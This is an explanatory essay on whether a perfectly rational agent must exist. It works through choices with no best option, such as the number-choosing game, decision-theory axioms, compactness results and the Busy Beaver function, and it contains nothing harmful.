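# Must a perfectly rational agent exist? Choices that have no best option

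## What would it mean for a perfectly rational agent to exist?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Much of it concerns an idealised agent that overlooks nothing, never miscalculates and always takes the best option available. Economists build models around this perfectly rational agent, philosophers judge real choices by it, and many artificial intelligence researchers have taken it as their goal. Doubts about whether such an agent could exist usually concern human weakness or the limits of computers, but there is also a purely logical doubt. An agent can take the best option only if there is one, and some choices that can be described, apparently without contradiction, have none. In the simplest example, a player names any whole number and receives that much utility, so she could always have done better by naming a larger number.

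People disagree about whether a choice with no best option makes perfect rationality impossible or only shows that the definition of perfect rationality is careless. The disagreement is hard to follow until "option", "utility", "best" and especially "exists" are defined.

### Options and utility

An option is one of the things an agent can do in a given choice, and the option set is all of them together. Each option leads to an outcome, or to one of several if the agent is unsure what will happen. Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Bentham and Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists today typically use it only for preference, so an agent who would rather give money away than spend it on dinners assigns more utility to giving.

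Utility is also different from money. Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 or nothing, while a pauper would be foolish to, because the same ducats matter differently to each. People don't spend utility, either. In a comment on *The Number Choosing Game*, an online essay about the whole-number example, one reader corrected others who took utility for something to save up and use later. Whatever the player would have bought is already part of the outcome, and the number measures how much she prefers that outcome as a whole.

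When an agent does not know which outcome will follow, decision theorists compare options by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
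| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. This answer depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities were instead 4 for walking dry with the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the three outcomes would keep their ranking, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it would have 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

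### Best options and least upper bounds

A best option is one that is at least as good as every other in the option set. Several options may tie for best. With the utilities in the table, taking the umbrella is best.

Suppose the walker also owns a heavier umbrella, equally waterproof, that would give her a utility of 4 in either weather. The light umbrella is better whether or not it rains, so the heavy one is a dominated option, meaning that some other available option is better however things turn out. She can rule it out without knowing the chance of rain.

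The least upper bound of an option set is the smallest number that no option's utility exceeds. If the options have utilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 1, the least upper bound is 1, but no option reaches it. Adding an option worth exactly 1 would give the set a best option. Some sets have no upper bound. For example, utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually exceed any given number.

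In both of these endless sets, every option has a better one above it. A best option can also be missing because the agent cannot compare its options. Someone may judge the life of an ascetic monk to be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as the life of a happy libertine. Neither life is then a best option, because neither is at least as good as the other, but neither is worse than any available option. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), a paper on rational choice without an optimum, follows the economist Amartya Sen in calling such an option "maximal" rather than best.

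If an agent can compare every pair of options, its maximal options are the same as its best options. An option that is not best is not at least as good as some other option, and since the agent can compare the two, the other must be strictly better. So when such an agent has no best option, there is a strictly better alternative to every option it could choose.

### Consistent preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences. The agent ranks lotteries, each of which gives certain outcomes with known probabilities, and its preferences must satisfy a set of axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents as four.

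Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B is better than A but worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for some improvement. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then B combined with some chance of a third lottery is at least as good as A combined with the same chance of that lottery.

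The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it can be led to lose money. Such an agent might consider B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but prefer A to C. If it starts with A, it is willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. It now has A again but less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

Independence is harder to defend, given people's actual preferences. In a version of a famous example by Maurice Allais, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a hundred tickets, which pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many take the certain $2,400. But if both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. This switch violates the axiom because both options changed in the same way, but some philosophers don't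 consider it irrational.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms count as consistent. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent that ranks all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes has consistent preferences exactly when it ranks them by expected utility, for some utility function that assigns a number to each outcome.

For example, suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Let Amsterdam have a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary (using 1 and 5 would put Bangkok at 4), but once they are chosen, her preferences determine the other utilities. The theorem establishes that the utility function represents her preferences, which doesn't require her to have any such numbers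 in her head.

### A complete ranking with no top

None of this guarantees a best option. Suppose an agent prefers larger whole numbers to smaller ones. Its ranking is complete, because one of any two different whole numbers is larger, and it has no cycles. If the agent ranks gambles with finitely many whole-number prizes by their average prize, its preferences also satisfy continuity and independence, and the utility of *n* is *n*. But there is no largest whole number, so the ranking has no best option.

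The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is usually stated for finitely many outcomes, so it is easy to miss that a best outcome need not exist in general. In a finite set, we can find one by starting at any outcome and repeatedly moving to a better one. A ranking without circles never leads back to an earlier outcome, so the process must stop, and it stops at an outcome that nothing beats. This is the reasoning behind a result of Sen's on which *Optimization and Beyond* relies. If the outcomes are the whole numbers and larger is better, the process never stops. *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, in Peterson's textbook, begins by picking out an optimal prize, which exists because the ranking is complete and the number of prizes is finite. The best prize is therefore a starting point of the proof rather than a result of it.

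A choice can lack a best option even when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose the traveller can choose any lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam except the certainty of Cardiff. Her expected utility equals her chance of going to Cardiff, which she can bring as close to 1 as she likes without reaching it. Her preferences satisfy the axioms. The theorem covers how she ranks lotteries, but whether she has a best option also depends on which lotteries are available to her.

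### What logic alone can guarantee

*The Number Choosing Game* concludes that the existence of perfect rationality "does not follow purely from the laws of logic". This claim is more limited than it may sound. On one standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, an argument is valid when it has no counterexample, a circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. "All swans observed so far have been white, so this swan is white" is invalid because the swan may be black. A claim that follows from logic alone has no premises, so it must be true under every consistent description. A single consistent description that makes it false is enough to show that it does not follow.

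The description can be physically absurd, but it must not contradict itself, and contradictions can be hard to spot. An irresistible force and an immovable object each sound possible, but nobody can consistently describe a world that has both. One commenter on the essay argued that the number game has the same fault because a utility maximiser cannot exist where there is no maximum utility. A maximiser is indeed incompatible with the game, but the game's rules mention only numbers and payoffs. The essay infers from those rules that no player is a maximiser, and does not assume that one is.

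Logicians often use a stricter notion of validity, on which an argument must stay valid whatever its non-logical words mean. The step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin" is then invalid, because it depends on what "cousin" means. The essay's conclusion would be true but trivial by that standard, because logic does not even guarantee that there are any agents. The interesting question is whether logic, together with the ordinary meanings of "rational", "better" and "number", guarantees that an agent could be perfectly rational whatever choice it faced.

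### Four claims about existence

"A perfectly rational agent exists" can mean at least four different things:

- *The single-choice claim:* in this particular choice, some agent takes a best option.
- *The class claim:* one agent takes a best option in every choice of a stated kind, for instance every choice among finitely many options.
- *The universal claim:* one agent takes a best option in every logically possible choice.
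- *The unsurpassability claim:* no possible agent is more rational than this one.

For the single-choice claim to hold, there must be a best option and an agent must take it. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, complains that economists tend to conflate these conditions, treating a proof that an agent's preferences have a maximum as proof that the agent finds it. The second condition is easy to meet if the agent need only be possible, because wherever there is a best option, one can describe an agent that takes it.

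For the class claim, one can imagine an agent with an enormous list that gives a best option for each choice in the class. For most interesting classes, no real machine could store or compute such a list. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has remarked that we cannot even maximise utility on a chessboard. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, therefore proposes a different target, bounded optimality. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so for a given class of environments one program, or several tied programs, will do best. He wanted a definition that "would necessarily have a solution", and he gets one by treating programs as the options. However, the best program for the machine may still choose badly on particular occasions.

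A single choice with no best option refutes the universal claim. Greater intelligence or speed would not help an agent facing such a choice, because there is no best option to find.

The unsurpassability claim compares agents, so its truth depends on how one ranks them, which is the main point in dispute. According to *The Number Choosing Game*, an agent that names *x* + 1 is more rational than one that names *x* and behaves identically everywhere else. On that ranking, the number game has no unsurpassable player. But someone might hold that failing to take a best option does not make an agent less rational when no best option exists. On that view, an agent could be unsurpassable without taking a best option in that game.

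The textbook definition of a rational agent in AI comes from Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (4th ed., 2020, chapter 2). For each possible percept sequence (the complete history of what the agent has perceived), a rational agent should select an action "expected to maximize its performance measure", given the evidence in that history and the agent's built-in knowledge. The performance measure is the criterion of success and plays the role of utility. Because the definition concerns expected success, a rational agent can still do badly through bad luck.

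An agent can satisfy this definition only if, after every history it might perceive, at least one available action has the highest expected performance. This is the class claim, applied to the choices that can arise in the agent's environment with the actions it has there. A robot vacuum cleaner with five possible movements always has a best one, so long as each movement has a definite expected performance, so the number game is not a counterexample in its case. *The Number Choosing Game* uses a very similar definition from Wikipedia, on which a rational agent always performs the feasible action with the best expected outcome. However, the essay applies "always" to hypothetical universes as well as to environments that someone might build, so an agent could meet its definition only if the universal claim were true.

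## How can a clearly described choice have no best option?

The number game comes from *The Number Choosing Game*, which the pseudonymous writer casebash posted in January 2016 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality. The player must name a single finite number, and she loses nothing by naming a long one.

Suppose some number *x* were a best option. The player could instead name *x* + 1, which is also finite and pays more, so *x* is not a best option. The same argument works for every *x*, so the game has no best option. The rules are still clear, because anyone can work out what a given number pays and which of two numbers pays more.

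A choice can have no best option even when the available utility is limited. When a reader suggested that unlimited utility was the problem, casebash answered with a variant in which the player may name any number below 100, but not 100 itself. No option is best, because for any number *x* the player names, the number halfway between *x* and 100 is also allowed and gives more utility. For example, 99.9 is better than 99, and 99.99 is better still.

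Small changes to the rules bring back a best option. If the player may also name 100, then 100 is best. If she must name a whole number below 100, then 99 is best, even though she still has infinitely many options (negative numbers are allowed).

### Earlier versions

Philosophers had been discussing similar choices for decades. In 1983 John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, a puzzle retold in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so whichever day the owner picks, the next day would have been better. The quality could rise without limit, as in the original number game, or approach a ceiling, as in the game below 100. The story fits both versions, and there is no best day in either.

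*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) cites the wine and Edward Gracely's "Devil's offer" of 1988 as forerunners of its own puzzles. In Gracely's story, a woman in Hell may play a game of chance once. She goes to Heaven forever if she wins and stays in Hell forever if she loses. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. If eternity in Heaven outweighs any number of days in Hell, even a tiny improvement in her chances is worth another day's wait, so she has no best day to play.

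This puzzle depends on the stakes being enormous. Waiting from day *n* to the next day raises her chance of winning by 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Suppose winning were worth only a million times as much to her as avoiding one more day's wait. Waiting another day would then be worthwhile only if it raised her chance by more than 1 in a million. It would raise it by 1 in 999,000 on day 998 but by only 1 in 1,001,000 on day 999, so she should play on day 999.

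Arntzenius and colleagues cite a more realistic variant from Cliff Landesman (1995). A donor puts money into a charitable trust, and when she ends the trust, the income will go towards fighting famine and poverty. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, so she could always do more good by waiting longer. No real fund can outgrow these problems forever, and once its growth falls behind, waiting may no longer do more good.

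The wine and the trust can each be described as a single choice or as a series of choices. The owner of the wine might choose a date now and keep to it, or decide every day whether to drink or wait. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, likewise distinguish a single choice among infinitely many options from an infinite sequence of choices with finitely many options each. When the owner chooses a date in advance, the wine puzzle is the number game with dates instead of numbers. Deciding day by day adds a difficulty, because an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

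Three years before casebash's post, Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, had described two games, one with unbounded utility and one with bounded utility. The unbounded game was essentially the number game. In the bounded game, the player names any real number *r* greater than 0 and receives 1 − *r*. Whatever *r* she names, *r*/2 would have been better. Her utility can approach 1 but never reach it. Armstrong concluded that the problem comes from having infinitely many options whose utilities have no maximum, not from unbounded utility.

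A standard example from economics is very close to the 1 − *r* game, which one reader said didn't seem to correspond to any real-world problem. Suppose a shop competes with a rival that charges £10 for the same product. Each of 100 customers buys one item from the cheaper seller, and if the prices are equal, half go to each. The shop has no costs, and its owner cares only about profit. At any price below £10 she gets every customer, so she makes £999 by charging £9.99 but only £500 by charging £10. She should therefore charge the highest price below £10, but if prices can include any fraction of a penny, there isn't one. Real shops charge whole pennies, so £9.99 is the best price in practice. But if an economist treats prices as continuous, which is often convenient, the owner in the model has no best option.

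### Comparison with linear programming

Mathematicians who work on optimisation are used to problems with no solution. In a comment on *The Number Choosing Game*, a reader called Vaniver compared the game to linear programming, a method for making a weighted sum as large as possible within limits. For example, a baker earns £3 for each tray of bread and £2 for each tray of cakes. Her oven holds four trays, and she can bake part of a tray. If she bakes *x* trays of bread and *y* trays of cakes, she earns 3*x* + 2*y* pounds. She wants to maximise this amount, where *x* + *y* is at most 4 and neither *x* nor *y* is negative.

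A linear programming problem has one of three results:

- *Solvable.* The baker should fill the oven with bread and earn £12.
- *Infeasible.* If a contract also requires her to bake at least five trays, no plan meets all the conditions.
- *Unbounded.* If the oven has unlimited space, she can earn more than any given amount.

The solvable version has infinitely many options, since the baker can divide her trays however she likes. But the permitted plans form a triangle, and a weighted sum over a triangle is always largest at one of the corners. Here the corners are baking nothing (£0), four trays of bread (£12) and four trays of cakes (£8). The simplex method, a common way to solve these problems, moves from corner to better corner without checking the other plans.

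The original number game is an unbounded problem of this kind, as casebash agreed. Vaniver also classed the game below 100 as unbounded, but that game doesn't fit any of the three results. Linear programming allows limits such as "at most 100", which include the endpoint, but not "less than 100". Under the limits it allows, if there is at least one feasible option and the weighted sum can't grow forever, some option reaches the highest possible value. In the game below 100, the utilities have a finite least upper bound, but no option reaches it.

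### Finite option sets

An agent with finitely many options and consistent preferences always has a best option, as shown in the earlier argument about moving to better outcomes. She can find it by comparing the options one at a time and keeping the better of each pair, which takes *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* options.

Completeness ensures that she can compare any two options, and transitivity ensures that her final choice is at least as good as everything she rejected. In the number game, each comparison is just as easy, but the player never reaches the end of the list.

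A choice among infinitely many options still has a best option if the options have only finitely many levels of utility, because the agent can pick any option at the highest level. A reader of Armstrong's post made this point but added that the problem returns when the options are lotteries. Two outcomes can then give infinitely many levels of *expected* utility and no best option, as with the traveller's lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

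Restricting decision theory to finite option sets would avoid all these cases, but Arntzenius and colleagues would accept this only as a last resort because it seems ad hoc. They object to requiring an upper limit on utility for the same reason, and such a limit would still leave the game below 100 without a best option.

It can also be unclear whether a real choice has finitely many options. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock considers an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 has the higher expected value. A plan to deliver it to office 2 and then recharge the battery may be better. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better than that, and a plan that also achieves some further goal may be even better. The robot can nearly always add something useful to its plan, so Pollock concludes that it usually has no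 optimal plan of this limited kind.

A robot could stop this endless improvement by choosing a "universal plan", which fixes what it will do in every situation for the rest of its existence and so leaves nothing to add. If the robot can distinguish only finitely many situations and has finitely many actions, there are finitely many universal plans, so one of them is best, by the argument above. But no robot could find it. Pollock points out that a machine that tracks just 300 yes-or-no facts must plan for 2<sup>300</sup> situations, or roughly 10<sup>90</sup>, many more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

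### Infinite option sets

Infinite option sets need other conditions to guarantee a best option. The best-known result is the extreme value theorem: a continuous function on a nonempty, closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. To apply it, we treat utility as the function and options as points on a line or in ordinary space, so that some options are closer together than others.

A set is bounded if all its members lie within some finite distance of a given point. The finite numbers go on forever, so they are not bounded. A set is closed if it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. The numbers below 100 are not closed, because they come arbitrarily close to 100 but don't include it. Utility is continuous if a small enough change in an option changes its utility only slightly.

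The proof starts with a sequence of options whose utilities climb towards the least upper bound. Since the set is bounded, infinitely many of these options must converge to some point. Since the set is closed, that point is itself an option. And since utility is continuous, that option's utility equals the least upper bound, so no option is better. If the utilities had no upper bound, we could instead take a sequence whose utilities rise without limit. Infinitely many of its options would also converge to an option in the set. By continuity, their utilities would then approach that option's finite utility, which contradicts their rising without limit.

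This argument fails in both number games. In the original game, the options 1, 2, 3 and so on don't crowd around any point. In the game below 100, the options 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on crowd around 100, which the player may not name.

The argument works without full continuity, as long as the utility at the crowding point is at least as high as the value that the sequence approaches. A function with this property is called upper semicontinuous. More exactly, utility *u* is upper semicontinuous at an option *x* if, for any margin *ε* greater than 0, every option close enough to *x* has a utility below *u*(*x*) + *ε*. Utility may jump up at *x*, but it must not suddenly drop there.

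Suppose the shop's owner may charge any price from £0 to £20 inclusive, which is a closed and bounded set. As she raises her price towards £10, her profit approaches £1,000, but at £10 it drops to £500 because half the customers go to her rival. Profit is not upper semicontinuous there, and she has no best price. Now suppose customers prefer her shop when the prices are equal. At £10 she keeps them all and earns £1,000. Her profit still isn't continuous, because it falls to zero as soon as she charges more than £10, but it is now upper semicontinuous, and her best price is £10.

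Compactness is a more general version of "closed and bounded" that also applies when the options are not points in ordinary space. A set is open if, whenever it contains a point, it also contains everything close enough to that point. A set of options is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets are enough to cover it. The set of numbers below 100 is not compact. The open sets "below 99", "below 99.9", "below 99.99" and so on together cover it, but any finite number of them leaves some numbers out.

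By a general theorem, an upper semicontinuous utility function on a non-empty compact option set reaches its maximum. Every finite set is compact. On a line or in ordinary space, the compact sets are exactly the closed and bounded ones.

The table shows which conditions each choice meets. It leaves out negative numbers and values of *r* above 1, which no player would want to name.

| Choice | Closed? | Bounded? | Upper semicontinuous? | Least upper bound | Best option |
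|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite number | Yes | No | Yes | None | None |
| Any number below 100 | No | Yes | Yes | 100 | None |
| Receive 1 − *r*, for any *r* above 0 | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | None |
| Shop, customers split at equal prices | Yes | Yes | No | £1,000 | None |
| Shop, customers prefer it at equal prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | £1,000 | £10 |

These conditions guarantee a best option, but a choice can have one without meeting them all. If a player may name any number below 100 but gets the most utility from naming 50, then 50 is best, even though the option set isn't closed.

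Which condition a choice breaks can also depend on how we label its options. Suppose the player in the original number game must name a number *x* that is at least 1. These numbers form a closed set that isn't bounded. If we instead label each option by 1 − 1/*x*, the labels run from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so they form a bounded set that isn't closed. The player still has the same choices and no best option.

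### Preferences without a utility function

Some agents' preferences can't be expressed by a utility function, for instance because the agent can't compare every pair of options. Theodore Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal Elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, and Mark Walker (1977), in *On the Existence of Maximal Elements*, proved a version of the theorem that covers many of these agents. It has three conditions:

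- The option set is compact and not empty.
- The agent's preferences never run in a circle, with each option better than the next and the last better than the first.
- For each option *x*, the options worse than *x* form an open set. So if *y* is worse than *x*, anything close enough to *y* is also worse than *x*.

Under these conditions, there is at least one option that nothing beats.

To prove it, suppose every option had a better one. Then each option would belong to the set of options worse than *x*, for some *x*. These open sets would cover the whole option set, so by compactness finitely many of them would cover it too. There would then be a finite list of options such that every option, including those on the list, is worse than something on the list. That can happen only if the preferences form a cycle, which the second condition rules out.

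Such an option is maximal, but not necessarily best, so the theorem guarantees a best option only for agents with complete preferences.

### Near-best options

Even when no option is best, an agent may be able to choose one that is nearly best. An option is near-best for a margin *ε* greater than 0 if its utility is within *ε* of the least upper bound of the options' utilities. If there is at least one option and this least upper bound is finite, near-best options exist for every margin, however small. If there were none for some *ε*, every option's utility would be below the least upper bound minus *ε*. That smaller number would then also be an upper bound, so the original could not be the least.

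In the game below 100, a player who wants to come within 0.01 of the limit can name 99.995, and she can meet smaller margins too. In the 1 − *r* game, she only needs to name an *r* no larger than her margin. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed to name 1 divided by a number too large for any computer to write out, collect almost exactly 1 unit of utility and "move on with my life".

The original number game has no near-best options, because its utilities have no upper bound. For any number the player names and any gap we specify, she could have done better by more than that gap. As casebash observes, a player who names a billion could have gained a billion billion billion with no more effort, even though someone who names 2 may seem foolish beside her. Comparing payoffs by ratio doesn't identify a near-best option either, because any player could also have received a million times her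 payoff.

Readers disagreed about this difference in the comments on Armstrong's post. One compared these choices to looking for the largest integer, and said that you can't find it but can get arbitrarily close. Another replied that however high you go, you are still infinitely far away. The reply is right about the original number game, but the first reader's point about getting arbitrarily close does fit the game below 100.

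Using different numbers for utility might seem to create near-best options in the unlimited game. Another reader of the same post suggested a scale for length of life on which one day is worth 1, two days 1.5, three days 1.75, and so on, approaching a limit of 2. Longer lives still rank above shorter ones, so if immortality is unavailable, there is no best length of life. But a long enough life is within any chosen margin of the limit.

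But the new scale changes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose every extra day was originally worth the same to her. Then she was indifferent between two days for certain and an even chance of one day or three. On the new scale, the two days are worth 1.5 and the gamble is worth only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 1.375, so she would prefer the two days. The new scale therefore represents different preferences. Whatever finite life the original agent chooses, she could still have chosen one that was better by any number of days.

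## Do unlimited time, effort and message length create the problem?

*The Number Choosing Game* describes the players in the number game as celestial beings who can name any number, however long, without taking any time or effort. Some readers objected that even an imaginary being can communicate only a finite amount. In response, casebash added a machine that gives the player, while she speaks, exactly enough utility to make up for the effort of speaking.

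These two devices remove different obstacles. With the machine, the time and effort of a long answer no longer count against the player, but a mortal player gets nothing if she dies before finishing, so she would also need to live long enough to finish. A celestial being needs neither the machine nor a long life. In both versions, naming *n* is worth *n* in total, so there is still no best number.

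casebash concedes that in our universe "there is a perfectly rational option". A real player has to balance the utility of a larger number against the time it takes to say and the risk of dying before she finishes. casebash therefore claims only that perfect rationality fails in a hypothetical universe, and leaves readers to look for realistic cases.

### Replies from physics

Many readers were unimpressed by a result about a hypothetical universe. ChristianKl, for example, commented on *The Number Choosing Game* that the game breaks basic physics by letting people state ever bigger numbers in no extra time, so it doesn't rule out perfect decision-makers in a world like ours. This objection is correct, and casebash had already granted it, but the universal claim also covers physically impossible choices.

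James Miller suggested that the game might break the laws of logic too. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that anyone who stepped into a world where matches didn't strike would cease to exist as organised matter, because the laws of nature are so closely connected. casebash answered that logic doesn't prohibit minds with infinitely many states. Yudkowsky's example supports the view that one can't change a single physical law and keep everything else the same, but a world where many laws differ from ours still involves no contradiction. To show that the game is logically impossible, Miller would have to derive a contradiction from its rules.

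Another reader, sullyj3, argued that a finite universe can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so at least one arrangement must have the highest utility. But a best outcome does not guarantee a best option, as the traveller's lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam showed. A finite universe rules out such cases only if it also limits the agent to finitely many actions or probabilities.

A reader called kithpendragon pointed out that a player who was still reciting digits when the universe ended would get nothing. Someone else replied that this was a problem for whoever built the game, since a player could type an expression such as "BB(BB(BB(...)))" and finish in seconds. BB is the Busy Beaver function, which grows extraordinarily fast. This makes it harder to restore a best option by limiting the length of the answer, because a short answer can name a very large number.

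### Limits on message length

Suppose the player may use at most *n* digits and no other symbols. She should write *n* nines, which gives her 10<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. With three digits, for example, her best option is 999. Similarly, if she may use at most two decimal places in the game below 100, her best option is 99.99. In both cases she would want to consider only finitely many messages.

The answer depends on the notation, though. If the player may also use powers, three nines are enough to write 9 to the power 9<sup>9</sup>, which has more than 369 million digits. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 1999 essay *Who Can Name the Bigger Number?* discusses this kind of contest. Each contestant has fifteen seconds to write a whole number on an index card, using mathematical notation or English, and must define it precisely enough for a mathematician to work out the number. Aaronson argues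 that a contestant with a more powerful notation will beat one who writes faster.

Letting messages name numbers in ordinary English leads to a contradiction. Aaronson considers the phrase "one plus the biggest whole number nameable with 1,000 characters of English text". The phrase is much shorter than 1,000 characters, so if it named a number, that number would be bigger than the biggest one nameable in 1,000 characters. To avoid this contradiction, we need a language with exact rules about which number, if any, each message names.

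Computer programs meet this requirement. There are only finitely many programs of a given length. Some of them run forever without producing a number, but each of the others stops and outputs a definite number, and one of those numbers is the largest. So a player who must submit a program of limited length has a best option, but no general method can find it.

### The Busy Beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó made this problem precise in 1962 using Turing machines, which are very simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule either halts the machine or determines what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A five-state machine has ten rules, each with 21 possibilities, so there are 21<sup>10</sup>,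 or about 17 trillion, five-state machines.

BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine can take and still halt, starting on a tape of zeros. (Radó's original version counted the 1s left on the tape.) The number game could be changed so that the player submits an *n*-state machine and receives one unit of utility for each step it takes, or nothing if it never halts. Her best option would then be a machine that halts after BB(*n*) steps.

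No program can calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could tell whether any given *n*-state machine halts by running it for BB(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs halt.

People can still work out particular values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that this was the maximum for a five-state machine that halts. The following year, one researcher predicted that nobody ever would. An online collaboration that began in 2022 proved it in 2024, as Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. The collaborators reduced the 17 trillion machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones.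 They wrote programs to decide whether whole families of these machines halt, and were left with 13 that needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into an endless loop. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, verified the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers completed a second version in July 2026 with a different proof assistant, Lean.

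A player can therefore take a best option without knowing that it is one. For example, a player limited to five states could have submitted the best machine in 1989, 35 years before anyone could prove that it was best.

With six states, nobody knows the best option. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys raised the lower bound on BB(6) and then, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, broke the record again nine days later. The second bound is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10, which BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed as the record at the end of October 2026. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>. The bound is the last of three towers of tens. The first has slightly more than eight tens (the notation extends to fractions), its value is the height of the second, and the second's value is the height of the third.

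The true value may be larger still. On 30 October 2026, the behaviour of 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, halts only if a certain sequence of numbers behaves in a particular way. This question resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The Collatz problem is unsolved, and mathematicians would have to solve the similar problem about Antihydra to determine BB(6).

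### Where standard set theory runs out

Mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), but these axioms are too weak to determine BB(*n*) for large enough machines. A machine can work through every possible proof in ZF and halt only if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but nobody can prove this from ZF's axioms, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency.

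So nobody can derive the value of BB(*n*) from those axioms either, where *n* is the machine's number of states. Anyone who could derive it could also run the machine for that many steps, see that it had not halted and conclude that it never would. That would prove in ZF that ZF is consistent.

In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Yedidia and Aaronson presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle. It had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, when four new machines in ten days brought the record down to 215. The 215-state machine has a formal proof in Rocq (formerly Coq). The value of BB(5) is provable, so the smallest *n* for which ZF can't prove the value of BB(*n*) is between 6 and 215.

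Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it was at most 20. After the new bound on BB(6), he wrote in the comments on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he had no idea where it was but should lower his guess.

A player restricted to 215 states still has a best option, because BB(215) is a definite finite number and some 215-state machine halts after exactly that many steps. This is true even though mathematicians can't determine the option's payoff from the standard axioms.

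### Costs of effort

We could make larger answers riskier instead of limiting the answer. Suppose the player names a number by pressing a button that many times, and each press has a 1% chance of killing her and leaving her with nothing. Her chance of surviving *n* presses is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, so naming *n* has an expected utility of *n* × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

One more press multiplies the expected utility by 0.99 × (*n* + 1)/*n*. This factor is greater than 1 when *n* is below 99, equal to 1 when *n* is 99, and less than 1 after that. So 99 and 100 presses tie for best, with an expected utility of about 36.6. If the button is safer, she should press it more times.

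| Chance of dying at each press | Best numbers | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 and 100 | 36.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 and 1,000 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 and 1,000,000 | 367,879 |
| Zero | None | No upper bound |

She has a best option as long as there is some risk, however small. But the best number grows without limit as the risk shrinks, and there is no best number when the risk is zero.

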